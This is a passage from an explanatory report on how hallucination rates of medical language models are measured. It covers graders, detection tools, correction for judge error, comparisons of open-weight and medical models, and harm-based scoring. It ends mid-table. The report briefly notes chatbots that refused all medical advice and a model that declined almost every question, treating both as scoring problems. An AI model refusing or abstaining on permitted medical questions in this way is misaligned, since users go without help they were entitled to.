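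Part of the contrast comes from the scoring rules. Most of the consequential errors were descriptions of non-existent treatment protocols, which the rules counted only in answers to fabricated questions. The study would have missed any protocol a model invented in reply to a sound question, so 1.8% may be too low.

With that reservation, the two rates show how much a headline figure depends on the mix of questions. If q is the share of questions with a false detail, the expected overall rate is

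26.7% × q + 1.8% × (1 − q).

In the benchmark, 45% of the questions contain a false detail (q = 0.45), and the formula gives 13.0%, the hallucination rate that Allaf and Ozcan report for all 500 answers. If one question in 20 contained a false detail, the same models would have a rate of about 3%, and if one in 100 did, about 2%, although the models would be no safer. Allaf and Ozcan warn against treating their rates as a measure of how often models hallucinate in ordinary use.

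A hospital could estimate q by checking a sample of its own notes, then use a model's false-premise rate to predict how many errors the model would pass on. The prediction would hold only if the errors in the notes resembled those in the test, and few hospitals' errors resemble a benchmark's fictional diseases. A model that accepts a false detail may also still get the rest of its answer right. In the long answers collected for AdversaRiskQA, misinformation in the prompt did not correlate significantly with how factual the model's output was.

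## Can the graders be trusted?

Every hallucination rate depends on a grader's verdicts, and all graders make mistakes. Some studies rely on clinicians and others on an LLM judge. Companies also sell detection tools, which flag unsupported statements in a model's answers. Researchers check clinicians by having two of them grade the same answers separately, and LLM judges and detection tools by comparing their verdicts with people's.

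### Checking people and LLM judges

Raw agreement between two graders can be misleading. If 95% of answers are sound, two graders who pass everything will always agree, although neither has caught a single error. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) had two physicians judge whether answers met written criteria from HealthBench. The physicians' kappa was 0.897, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A third physician settled the disagreements. GPT-4.1 matched the final verdicts on 189 of 197 answers (95.9%). The team had already removed criteria without a clear pass or fail, so this was a fairly easy test for a judge.

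Judging is harder in HalluHard, because the judge must find the source a model cites and decide whether that source supports the claim. To check the judge, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students mark more than 120 claims from ten answers, which took about ten hours. They also tested SAFE, an older checker that reads only the snippets shown in search results, and an OpenAI model with web search.

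| Comparison | Agreement on whether the source exists | Agreement on whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The two students with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The judge is very good at detecting invented sources but less good at checking what real sources contain. All the claims came from the research questions, so the check included no medical guidelines. The check was also small. With 120 independent claims, the 95% confidence interval for the 87.9% would be about 81% to 93%, and HalluHard's judge did better than SAFE on only about seven claims.

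These percentages also don't show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient. A claim fails if either check fails, so the judge's overall verdict could differ from the students' on up to about 15% of claims (3.0% + 12.1%). If the judge were equally accurate on medical guidelines, the 29.2% failure rate of Claude Opus 4.5 with web search could be anywhere from 14% to 44% by the students' standards. The extremes are unlikely because they would require every mistake to go in the same direction.

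The choice of judge also matters. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare candidate judges' verdicts on the questions where the judges disagreed most, without knowing which model had produced each verdict. Gemini 3 Flash was generally an excellent judge but was far too lenient when giving numerical scores. The team used two judges for almost all its open-ended benchmarks to limit the effect of any one model's biases.

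Even a perfect judge can give a wrong verdict if the answer key is flawed. A physician who reviewed samples from four medical question sets for Warner and colleagues found some questions impossible to answer, including one about a photograph that was not provided. Some newer judges can correct a poor reference answer. This can make the verdict more accurate, but the judge is then no longer applying the benchmark's own standard.

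### Can a model recognise a false medical answer?

*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 10,000 question-and-answer pairs derived from PubMedQA. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model received each question with its research abstract and correct answer, and wrote a false answer of similar length. Three smaller models then saw the false answer beside the correct one, without the abstract, and chose the one that seemed more accurate. The team kept false answers that fooled at least one of the three, and rated them easy if they fooled one model, medium if two, and hard if all three.

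Another program checked that the false answer did not mean the same as the correct one. If an answer failed either test, the generator tried again with feedback. After repeated failures, the team used the attempt most similar to the correct answer and labelled it easy, so a few of the "false" answers may be correct.

Each model saw a question with one answer and had to decide whether the answer was hallucinated. The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, and recall, the share of hallucinated answers that are flagged. GPT-4o had the best score, 0.737 overall and 0.625 on the hard set. If half the answers in the hard set are hallucinated, flagging every answer would score 0.667, which is higher than GPT-4o's score on that set.

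GPT-4o scored much higher when it was given the abstract, reaching 0.877 overall and 0.811 on the hard set. A judge that grades closed-book answers without looking anything up is therefore likely to be much less reliable than one that has the relevant source.

The team also let models answer "not sure". GPT-4o's F1 score rose from 0.737 to 0.795, but it gave a verdict on only 33.9% of the items. Qwen2.5-14B improved more, from 0.619 to 0.762, and gave a verdict on 27.9%. The "not sure" option could be useful for a hospital that can send the remaining answers to a clinician, but in a benchmark it leaves about two-thirds of the answers ungraded, and those are probably the difficult ones.

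Only 0.5% of MedHallu's false answers contain the most familiar kind of hallucination, fabricated evidence such as an invented trial, while 76% misinterpret the question. In one example, the question is whether high-dose vitamin C improves survival in sepsis, and the answer says, correctly but irrelevantly, that vitamin C is water-soluble and supports the immune system. In a test with a small Qwen model, fabricated evidence was the easiest type to detect (76.6%) and incomplete answers were the hardest (54%). A low score on MedHallu therefore doesn't show that a judge would miss an invented trial.

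Newer results are only modestly better, though the set-ups differ. *CareGuardAI* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.785 on 200 MedHallu samples for a checker that rates hallucination risk from 1 to 5. The checker reliably caught fabricated mechanisms but was weaker on plausible, subtle errors. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) gives a mean accuracy of 73.9% for a 4-billion-parameter model with retrieval. That figure averages MedHallu with Med-HALT's none-of-the-above test, so it is not directly comparable with the F1 scores.

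### Detection tools tested by the companies that sell them

Blue Guardrails compared seven detection tools on PlaceboBench, its set of 483 answers based on European medicine documents. Six of the tools correctly identified whether an answer contained a hallucination in 53.6% to 62.3% of cases. The seventh, the company's own product, was correct in 94.4%.

About 45% of the answers contained a hallucination, so a program that never flagged anything would be right about 55% of the time. The weakest of the six tools, from Vectara, did slightly worse than that, and the best, from Amazon, did only about seven points better. RAGAS, an open-source tool, scored 62.0% with GPT-5.2 as its judge, so using a strong model evidently does not guarantee a good detector.

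Blue Guardrails' conflict of interest matters more here than it did for the models' hallucination rates, because its own product scored highest. A company that writes the marking rules can design a detector to follow them, which gives it an advantage even if it runs the test honestly. The 94.4% figure should be confirmed on answers that the company did not select or mark.

The set-up also affected the other tools' scores. For three of them, including Vectara's and Amazon's, the company chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 score, which tends to favour flagging more answers and can lower accuracy. Microsoft's tool could not process more than 55,000 characters of documents, so its result covers only 294 of the 483 answers.

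On the harder task of marking the exact unsupported passages, three rival tools had F1 scores of 22% to 24%, compared with 92.3% for Blue Guardrails. Small differences in where a marked passage starts and ends can affect these scores. Suppose an annotator marks six unsupported words and a tool flags the whole 20-word sentence. If the score counts overlapping words, precision is 30%, recall is 100% and F1 is 46%, although the tool found the error. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination detection benchmarks, finds that such differences can substantially change results and proposes an additional score based on whether the annotator's passage contains the tool's, or the reverse. It also warns against comparing detectors' scores across benchmarks that define hallucination differently.

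Other vendors' tests have the same problem. The *AI Guardrails Index*, published by Guardrails AI (a different company from Blue Guardrails), ranks two of Guardrails AI's own tools first. One is a version of MiniCheck, which was one of the tools that scored 22% to 24% in the Blue Guardrails test.

### An automated detector with seven checkers

Pan and colleagues built their own hallucination detector for a study of red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). Their hallucination test used 131 fixed prompts, all of which had previously caused GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to hallucinate. In other parts of the study, automated attackers changed their prompts in response to the model's replies.

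The detector sorts errors into seven categories:

- false or outdated medical facts
- wrong or fabricated citations
- faulty medical reasoning
- ignored, distorted or invented details from the prompt
- harmful or unsafe recommendations
- failure to follow instructions
- other inaccuracies

OpenAI's o3 model checks for each category separately. GPT-4o chooses which checks to run, always including those for facts and safety, and then gives a final verdict.

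The team tested the detector on 131 hallucinated answers and 129 answers that physicians had approved. It classified 81.9% correctly, caught 83.2% of the hallucinated answers and had a precision of 79.8%. When the team used Claude models instead, agreement with the physicians' labels fell from a kappa of 0.638 to 0.369, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 68% because about half the answers were hallucinated. Changing the judge model would therefore noticeably change the measured rates.

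The test may also have been easier than real grading. The hallucinated answers came from older models and the sound ones from HealthBench's ideal replies, so differences in style could have helped the detector tell them apart.

### How grading errors distort a rate

Sensitivity and specificity describe a grader's mistakes. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of hallucinated answers that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes.

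Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are hallucinated, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. The judge flags 180 of the 200 hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 120 of the 800 sound ones. The observed rate is 300/1,000 = 30%, although the true rate is 20%. In general,

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true).

Solving for the true rate gives

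true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the numbers above, the corrected rate is (0.30 + 0.85 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15/0.75 = 20%. Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests since 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

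The observed rate is too high when true hallucinations are rare, because there are many sound answers to flag by mistake. It is too low when they are common, because the judge has more chances to miss them. The two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity),

which is 60% for the judge in the example.

Pan and colleagues report a headline rate of 74%, but their averages of 62.6% for nine closed models and 72.5% for six open-weight models combine to 66.6%. The headline rate seems to have been corrected upward for detector error, while the two averages seem to be uncorrected. The published scores imply that the detector's specificity is about 0.80, and with a sensitivity of 0.832, the formula turns 66.6% into about 74%.

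A detector with the same error rates would be a poor choice for a benchmark where hallucinations are rare. Specialists found hallucinations in 1.9% of the answers to patients' questions about hip disease. This detector would be expected to flag about 21% of those answers, nearly all of them wrongly.

Researchers have to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from human-graded answers, which adds uncertainty. If the 0.90 and 0.85 in the example came from 100 hallucinated and 100 sound answers, the method of Lee and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 27% for the true rate. Having the judge grade more answers would not narrow this range. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, so having people grade more sound answers would help more than having them grade more hallucinated ones.

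The correction can also make comparisons between models less accurate. Suppose two models both have a true hallucination rate of 20%, but the judge's specificity is 0.85 for the first and 0.75 for the second, perhaps because the second writes longer answers. The observed rates are 30% and 38%. If researchers correct both using the judge's error rates on the first model's answers, they get 20% and 31%, so the false gap grows from 8 points to 11. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this problem and shows that it becomes severe when the judge is weak, because the formula then divides by a small number. Researchers can avoid it by checking the judge separately on each model's answers.

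Many studies publish uncorrected rates. *CuraView* (2026) used a detector on 25 hospital discharge summaries written by Meditron-7B, an open-weight medical model, and flagged 45 of 154 sentences (29.2%). It calls this a screening estimate that physicians have not validated. A detector with the error rates in the worked example would flag 29.2% of sentences if the true rate were about 19%.

### Medical inference or fabrication?

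The correction assumes that people agree on the right verdict. *Beyond Literal Summarization*, by the research team at the company Augnito, shows how much the hallucination rate can depend on the grading rule. A model wrote notes from 100 medical consultations, and two versions of an LLM judge compared them with the transcripts. The strict version flagged every claim the transcript did not state explicitly. The lenient version accepted paraphrases and any inference a trained clinician would reasonably draw, and it could look up terms in medical reference sources.

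| Grader | Mean hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Strict judge | 35.2% |
| Lenient judge | 9.1% |
| Human annotators | 10.4% |

One patient had burning stomach pain and had taken ibuprofen almost every day for six months, sometimes without food. The doctor ordered a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers, but never named a diagnosis. The model's note listed peptic ulcer disease, which the strict judge labelled a hallucination and the lenient judge accepted as a reasonable inference. Penalising such inferences could push developers towards models that copy the conversation and leave out the medical assessment doctors need.

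But inference explains only part of the difference. The study lists ten claims from this consultation on which the judges disagreed, and five of them concern only wording. For example, the strict judge rejected "emesis" for vomiting and "lisinopril" for Zestril, a brand name of the same drug. A competent judge could accept these even under a strict rule. The team changed the rule and gave the judge reference sources at the same time, so its results don't show how much each change contributed. The lenient judge's average is close to the human one, but the lenient judge and the humans could still have flagged different claims.

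The same consultation also supports a strict rule. The lenient judge accepted the statement that the patient was "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard summary for someone with normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs. It also accepted a plan to consider a specialist referral if symptoms persisted, though the doctor never mentioned this plan. Both statements are medically plausible, but a colleague who reads the note would believe the doctor had made that observation and that plan.

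The note also gives the patient's age as 54 and his smoking history as 15 pack-years, although the transcript includes neither figure. He said only that he had smoked for about 15 years. One pack-year means a pack a day for a year, so the figure would be right only if he smoked about a pack a day. Doctors use pack-years to help decide who should be offered lung cancer screening, so a wrong figure could affect his care. Neither the age nor the pack-year figure appears in the study's list of example claims.

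A strict rule is also easier for different graders to apply consistently, because they don't have to decide how much inference is reasonable. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* is similarly cautious and labels an answer unsafe if missing or conflicting information leaves a significant safety concern unresolved. This makes sense for a program that holds back doubtful answers for review, where a false alarm only leads to a second look. A published hallucination rate would be more informative if unsupported inferences were reported separately from contradictions and invented details, so that readers could see how much of the total depends on the strict rule.

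## Do open-weight or medical models hallucinate more than closed general ones?

In most published comparisons, closed general models have the lowest hallucination rates, and open-weight models with extra medical training often have the highest. But the medical models in these tests tend to be smaller and older than the models they are compared with, and some closed models could search the web when the open-weight ones could not. Any of these differences could produce a gap by itself.

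### Eleven models on seven tasks

The main evidence that medical models hallucinate more comes from the November 2025 revision of a study by Kim and colleagues, which compared seven general and four medical models on seven tasks. The medical models had a median hallucination rate of 48.7% of responses, about twice the general models' 23.4%.

The seven tasks come from Med-HALT. Three are misleading multiple-choice tests, and four test recall of articles in PubMed, the US index of medical research. In the recall tests, the model must give an article's web link when shown its title or abstract, or its title when shown a link or ID number.

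These recall tasks are a poor measure of clinical knowledge. A model could correctly state every fact in an article about insulin but fail to give the article's PubMed ID. Larger models can memorise more of these rare details, so the tasks probably favour size over medical training.

According to the March 2025 version of the study, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses a quarter of a point, so a model with 60 right answers out of 100 scores (60 − 0.25 × 40)/100 = 0.5. Taken literally, the formula treats an abstention as a wrong answer, so a model is penalised as much for abstaining as for inventing an answer.

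That version included three medical models, PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca-13B and AlpaCare-13B, all adapted from Meta's Llama models. PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca date from April 2023, while the general models included OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025. The medical models had hallucination rates of around 60%. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight general model, was among the best performers, so open weights did not always mean a high rate.

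The revision includes a more recent medical model, Google's open-weight MedGemma. Its share of hallucination-free responses ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%, compared with 87.6% for Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both came out in 2025, so age can't explain this gap, but size might, since MedGemma is almost certainly much smaller. MedGemma's results also varied by 33 points, more than the 25-point gap between the two groups' medians.

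Kim and colleagues also found that prompting Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason step by step reduced its hallucinated responses from 12.4% to less than 3%. In the March version, this prompt was the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question. Older models, including the medical ones, often had a low hallucination-free share on plain questions, but this prompt, web search or instructions not to make things up could raise it. A ranking based on plain questions may therefore understate how well a medical model can perform with a better set-up.

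Kim and colleagues also asked seven annotators with medical degrees or similar expertise to mark hallucinations in answers about 20 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models had to put events in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. All five models in the March version of this audit were closed general models, so it can't show whether medical models hallucinate more.

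Hallucination rates varied widely among the closed models in this study. GPT-4o's rate was 24.6% for ordering events, 18.7% for laboratory results and 22.0% for diagnoses. OpenAI's o1 had rates of 0.25%, 0.25% and 0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were almost as low. The exact figures are uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. Their labels for the type of hallucination scored only 0.27 on an overlap index where 1 means identical labels. In one timeline, one annotator objected to a missing stomach operation, while two others objected to how the answer dated the patient's visits or findings.

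### Medical models against a general model of similar size

A fairer comparison would use models of about the same size, all with downloadable parameters. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison, although its main aim was to detect hallucinations from a model's internal activity. The study tested three medical models and one general model on questions from MedQA, PubMedQA and MedMCQA, which is drawn from Indian medical entrance exams.

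| Model | General model it started from | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-7B, February 2023 | 57.3% |
| Meditron-7B | Llama-2-7B, July 2023 | 55.7% |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct, September 2023 | 44.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None: it is itself general, July 2024 | 20.8% |

The study classifies answers as either correct or hallucinated, so these figures are close to ordinary error rates. All four models are open-weight and have seven or eight billion parameters, so size and openness can't explain the gap. The age of the underlying general models could explain it, since the rates fall in the order in which those models were released, which would happen by chance about one time in 24. Llama 3.1 also had general training in following instructions, which helps a model answer in the expected form.

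In the patient-record test by Liao and colleagues, BioMistral-7B also did far worse than Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Again, the medical model was built on an older base model.

Isolating the effect of medical training requires testing the same general model before and after that training, with the same questions and prompts. For BioMistral-7B, this would mean also testing Mistral-7B-Instruct. If Mistral hallucinated on 50% of the questions, medical training would have helped, even though BioMistral still did much worse than Llama 3.1, but if Mistral's rate were 35%, the training would have done harm.

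Li and colleagues came closer to this design by training copies of one model on different medical data. The copies with better exam results did hardly any better on fake questions. But the experiment did not include the model without medical training, so we can't tell whether that training raised or lowered the hallucination rate.

Models that read medical images show a similar split. *MedVH*, a benchmark with six types of task, found that medical image-and-text models hallucinated more than general ones despite doing better on standard medical tasks. The medical models were fine-tuned on small datasets.

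*OpenMedLM* reports that careful prompting of an open-weight model can outperform medical training on medical question answering. This result concerns accuracy, so it doesn't show which approach hallucinates less, but it weakens the case for choosing a medical model by default.

Together, these studies are good evidence that the medical models of 2023 and 2024 hallucinate more than newer general models, but much weaker evidence that medical training causes hallucinations. A developer could apply the same training to a stronger base model and get a much lower rate.

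### Medical chatbots that run on ChatGPT

Developers can also make a medical chatbot without changing a model's parameters. OpenAI's GPT Store offers versions of ChatGPT that developers have customized with instructions and sometimes tools, such as web search. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) identified 6,233 medical chatbots there in January 2026, tested 1,500 of them, and compared these with ten open-source models, mostly medical, dating from November 2022 to September 2024.

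Each model answered a diagnostic question from MedQA five times. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 1 for consistency with the question, factual accuracy, completeness, reliable citations and justified inferences. The chatbots averaged 0.92 and the open-source models 0.46. A short, correct answer can lose points for being incomplete or lacking citations, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean more hallucination.

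The study also compared chatbots by popularity, measured by their number of conversations.

| Popularity | Chatbots tested | Score below 0.8 | Score of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1,000 | 25% | 70% |
| Middle | 250 | 22% | 78% |
| Bottom | 250 | 30% | 68% |

Popular chatbots were no more reliable than those in the middle group, and their lead over the bottom group was small enough to be due to chance. Within the top 1,000, the correlation between score and number of conversations was close to zero (−0.03). Users apparently don't notice the errors or don't let them affect which chatbot they use. Since all the chatbots run on OpenAI's models, the differences probably come mostly from developers' instructions and random variation between answers.

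Five of the 1,500 chatbots scored zero because they refused to give medical advice. A refusal contains no false medical statement, so these zeros are misleading as a measure of hallucination, but they barely affect the average.

Ogundoyin and colleagues manually checked the results for 300 chatbots and agreed with the automatic scoring in 90.5% to 94.0% of cases, with a kappa of 0.82. The check supports the chatbots' scores but did not include the open-source models, whose answers may look quite different.

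The judge alone can't explain the gap between 0.92 and 0.46, but the ChatGPT models are current, while the open-source models are much older and mostly much smaller. Nine of the ten open-source models have between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The exception, Galactica, has 120 billion and scored highest, at 0.65, although it is the oldest. Among the smaller models, the three from 2023 average 0.34 and the six from 2024 average 0.48. Size and release date both seem to matter even among the open-source models.

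In the study, the open-source models averaged slightly higher than the chatbots (−3.53 versus −3.63) on BARTScore, which estimates how well an answer fits the question's text. Higher is better. But two of the open-source models, MedAlpaca and Apollo, have identical results to four decimal places on this measure and two others, which looks like a copying error. Without them, the open-source average falls to −4.00, below that of the chatbots.

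### Open-weight and closed models on the same tests

Hallucination rates from different benchmarks aren't comparable, so the table compares open-weight and closed models only within the same benchmark. Lower is better in every row. Ranges run from the best model or setting to the worst.

| Test | Share counted | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, false medical details | Unmet criteria | 29.1% to about 48% | 38.8% to 59.0% |
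| Fan and colleagues, guidelines without search | Failed claims | 72.7% to 95.7% | 88.1% to 95.0% |
| Xiong and colleagues, factual questions, no drug label | Failed answers | 63% to 76% | 76% to 99.8% |
| Xiong and colleagues, same questions, whole label | Failed answers | 44% to 49% | 47% to 50% |
| Pan and colleagues, prompts that misled older models | Flagged answers, average | 62.6% | 72.5% |
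| Cao and colleagues, hip disease, with search | Answers with a hallucination | 0% to 5.6% | 1.4% (one model) |
| Blue Guardrails, medicine documents | Answers with a hallucination | About 65% (Claude Opus 4.6) | Lower (Kimi K2.5) |

The failed answers about drug labels include omissions and needless abstentions, so those two rows overstate hallucination for both groups. The last row covers only one model of each kind.

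The best closed model beats the best open-weight one in most rows, but the two groups overlap. On the guideline questions, for example, DeepSeek-V3.2 did better than GPT-5 without reasoning.

The open-weight Kimi K2.5 did better than the closed Claude Opus 4.6 on the medicine documents, which is a clearer reversal. A model that knows more medicine can do worse on a test that counts every unsupported addition, because it has more to add.

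DeepSeek-R1 also beat GPT-4.1 overall on the false-detail questions from Lu and colleagues, although GPT-4.1 did better in the dialogues. But DeepSeek-R1 was also the judge, so it may have favoured answers written in its own style. Its overall lead is weak evidence until an independent judge grades the same answers.

The review *Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models* reports that the open-weight models Llama 2 and Falcon beat the closed models GPT-3.5 and Text-Davinci on all hallucination tasks in the original Med-HALT tests of 2023. Llama 2 70B, the best model on the false-confidence test, was still only 42% accurate. More recently, an open-weight Qwen3 model had the highest average score on AdversaRiskQA.

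### Size, release date, search and abstention

Publishing a model's parameters doesn't change the text it generates, so its hallucination rate should stay the same if the prompt and settings do. The gap between open-weight and closed models must therefore come from other differences between them.

Model size is one factor in how well models do. On drug label questions asked without the label, Llama 3.3 70B did as well as the closed GPT-4o-mini, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got almost nothing right. Small closed models can do badly too. On the guideline questions, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse than any open-weight model. But large models can also do badly, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, did almost as badly as those two.

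Model size matters more when the model has to recall the facts. On the same drug label questions, the closed models' lead nearly vanished once the models were given the label. *OpenMedLM* emphasises that open-weight models let hospitals keep patient data on their own machines. A hospital that uses one may lose little accuracy if its system always supplies the right document, but the loss could be considerable if the model has to answer from memory.

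Search tools can create a much larger gap than the difference between models. On the guideline questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate by 56 percentage points. Without search, the best closed model and the best open-weight model were 15 points apart. The open-weight models had no search in that test, so comparing Opus 4.5 with search to DeepSeek-V3.2 without it would mainly measure the effect of search.

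The hip disease study avoids this problem because all six models could search. It also has the newest models in the table. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the only open-weight one, hallucinated in one of 72 answers, or 1.4%, while the five closed models did so in seven of 360, or 1.9%. This is encouraging for open-weight models, but the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's rate runs from about 0.2% to 7.5%. The patients' questions were also easy enough that nearly all the models did well, so harder questions might still show a difference.

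Release dates also distort comparisons. If a test compares an open-weight model from 2023 with a closed one from 2025, the difference in their results partly reflects two years of progress. Even a fair comparison soon goes out of date, because developers keep releasing new models of both kinds.

Differences in how often models decline to answer can reverse the order. On AA-Omniscience, the small open-weight MiniCPM5-1B had a far lower hallucination rate than the closed Claude Fable 5.1, probably because it declined to answer almost everything. A clinic that chose MiniCPM5-1B for its low rate would get very little help from it.

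## What does a hallucination rate say about harm to patients?

Most hallucination rates don't include harmful omissions. For example, a model that declines nearly every question may not advise someone who describes chest pain to call an ambulance. Most rates also give a wrong page number in a citation the same weight as a tenfold overdose. To assess harm, researchers have to judge how dangerous each false statement is and what the answer should have contained.

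### False answers and dangerous answers

Some studies count inaccurate answers and harmful ones separately. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, 8 of 44 answers about a wrist injury (18.2%) contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, but none met the criterion for potentially harmful advice. With only 44 answers, the true harm rate could still be as high as about 8%. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), Draelos and colleagues tested four chatbots on 222 patient questions and found that 5% to 13% of answers were unsafe. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that many more answers in the same study were problematic in some way, from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama.

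Unsafe answers can also outnumber factual errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers 150 answers from each of three chatbots to patients' questions about breathing problems.

| Model | Answers with a major factual error | Answers with a major safety error |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4 (2.7%) | 5 (3.3%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 (5.3%) | 9 (6.0%) |
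| Grok 4.1 | 11 (7.3%) | 15 (10.0%) |

At least six of the unsafe answers therefore contained no major factual error. For example, an answer could describe asthma correctly but not say that a reader who is too breathless to speak should get emergency help.

Models with the same rate of false statements can differ in how much key information they omit. In *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A*, none of 100 answers from five models gave harmful advice or directly contradicted the guidelines, so a rate that counts only contradictions would be zero for all five. However, Kimi and Gemini left out more key information than the others.

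### How NOHARM scores harm

The NOHARM benchmark measures potential harm directly. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025, revised 2026) built it from 100 electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. They chose cases from ten specialties and altered the details to protect patients' identities. Eight language models then proposed both sensible and harmful actions a doctor might take in each case, and a physician merged the duplicates, leaving 4,249 actions.

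Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each of these actions on a scale from 1 to 9. A rating of 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, 8 means moderate harm and 7 mild harm. A rating of 1 means that recommending the action could cause severe harm, 2 means moderate harm and 3 mild harm. Ratings from 4 to 6 are for actions that could reasonably be either recommended or left out. An error that would otherwise count as severe is lowered to moderate unless all three physicians rated it severe.

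Two Gemini models match the advice in each answer to the list of actions. On a sample of 1,410 labels, the models agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another (kappa 0.80 and 0.78, respectively).

The revised study compares 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was safer than no advice.

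A claim-by-claim check would miss most of these omissions. It could also miss harmful recommendations, which may not contain any false statements. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro called a cautious second attempt reasonable and listed precautions, including a warning that she could have a worse reaction. Gemini's answer was weaker because of bad judgement rather than an invented fact.

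NOHARM would miss many hallucinations because Wu and colleagues did not score citations. A model could invent a guideline to support the right treatment without losing points.

Their main score also weights errors by severity, at 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. Suppose a patient needs four actions with weights of 24, 8, 1 and 1, for a total of 34. An answer that includes every action except the most important one has a weighted recall of 10/34, or 29%, while an answer with only the most important action has 24/34, or 71%. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they kept the ranking of models stable, so a weight of 24 doesn't mean that severe harm is 24 times as bad for a patient as mild harm.

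The severe-error rates describe what could happen if a doctor followed the answer as a complete plan. Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of injury in practice. Their automatic grader often counts an action as missing when the answer only implies it, which raises the rates, but requiring all three physicians to agree lowers them. The rates also may not apply to simple questions or hospital emergencies, because the cases are puzzling ones that a primary care doctor referred to a specialist.

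### Why a "problematic" answer may contain no hallucination

Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published another widely reported figure in BMJ Open in April 2026. They asked five chatbots 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject rated the answers using preset criteria, according to Patient Safety Learning (2026). HealthDay (2026) reports that the experts rated 30% of the 250 answers (75) somewhat problematic and 19.6% (49) highly problematic.

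BMJ Group's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, defines an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead lay readers to a treatment that may not work, or to harm, if they followed it without professional guidance. The experts considered accuracy, completeness and false balance, which is treating scientific and unscientific claims as equally credible.

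A problematic answer can consist entirely of true statements. For example, a chatbot asked which alternative clinics can cure cancer might accurately list five real clinics, their addresses and the treatments they offer. The list could persuade a patient to give up effective treatment. Conversely, an answer that recommends the right vaccine and cites a non-existent trial contains a hallucination, but the advice is safe to follow.

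Tiller and colleagues scored references separately. ScienceAlert reports that the median reference list was only 40% complete, and that no chatbot produced a fully accurate list in 25 attempts. Some references were entirely fabricated. These results are closer to a hallucination rate than the 19.6% is, although they also include broken links and wrong author names.

The experts rated 40 of 125 answers to open-ended questions highly problematic (32%), compared with 9 of 125 answers to closed questions (7%). The researchers had worded the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, which probably raised both figures, and they used the free versions available in February 2025. ScienceAlert argues that most people use free versions and ask open-ended questions, so the test may be more realistic than it sounds. That is a good reason to give more weight to the 32% than to the 7%, but newer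 models could do much better on either type of question.

The reports disagree about Grok, the worst performer. BMJ Group says 29 of Grok's 50 answers (58%) were highly problematic, while ScienceAlert says 58% were problematic to any degree. ScienceAlert's version is more plausible. If BMJ Group's were right, the other four chatbots combined would have given only 20 highly problematic answers, yet the study found no significant overall difference in quality among the five.

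### What an abstention costs

A hypothetical example shows how counting omissions can change a ranking. Model A answers all 100 questions in a test, and eight of its answers contain a false statement. Model B answers 60 questions and abstains on the other 40, and two of its answers contain a false statement. For simplicity, neither model leaves anything important out of the answers it gives. The example uses the weights from NOHARM.

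| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
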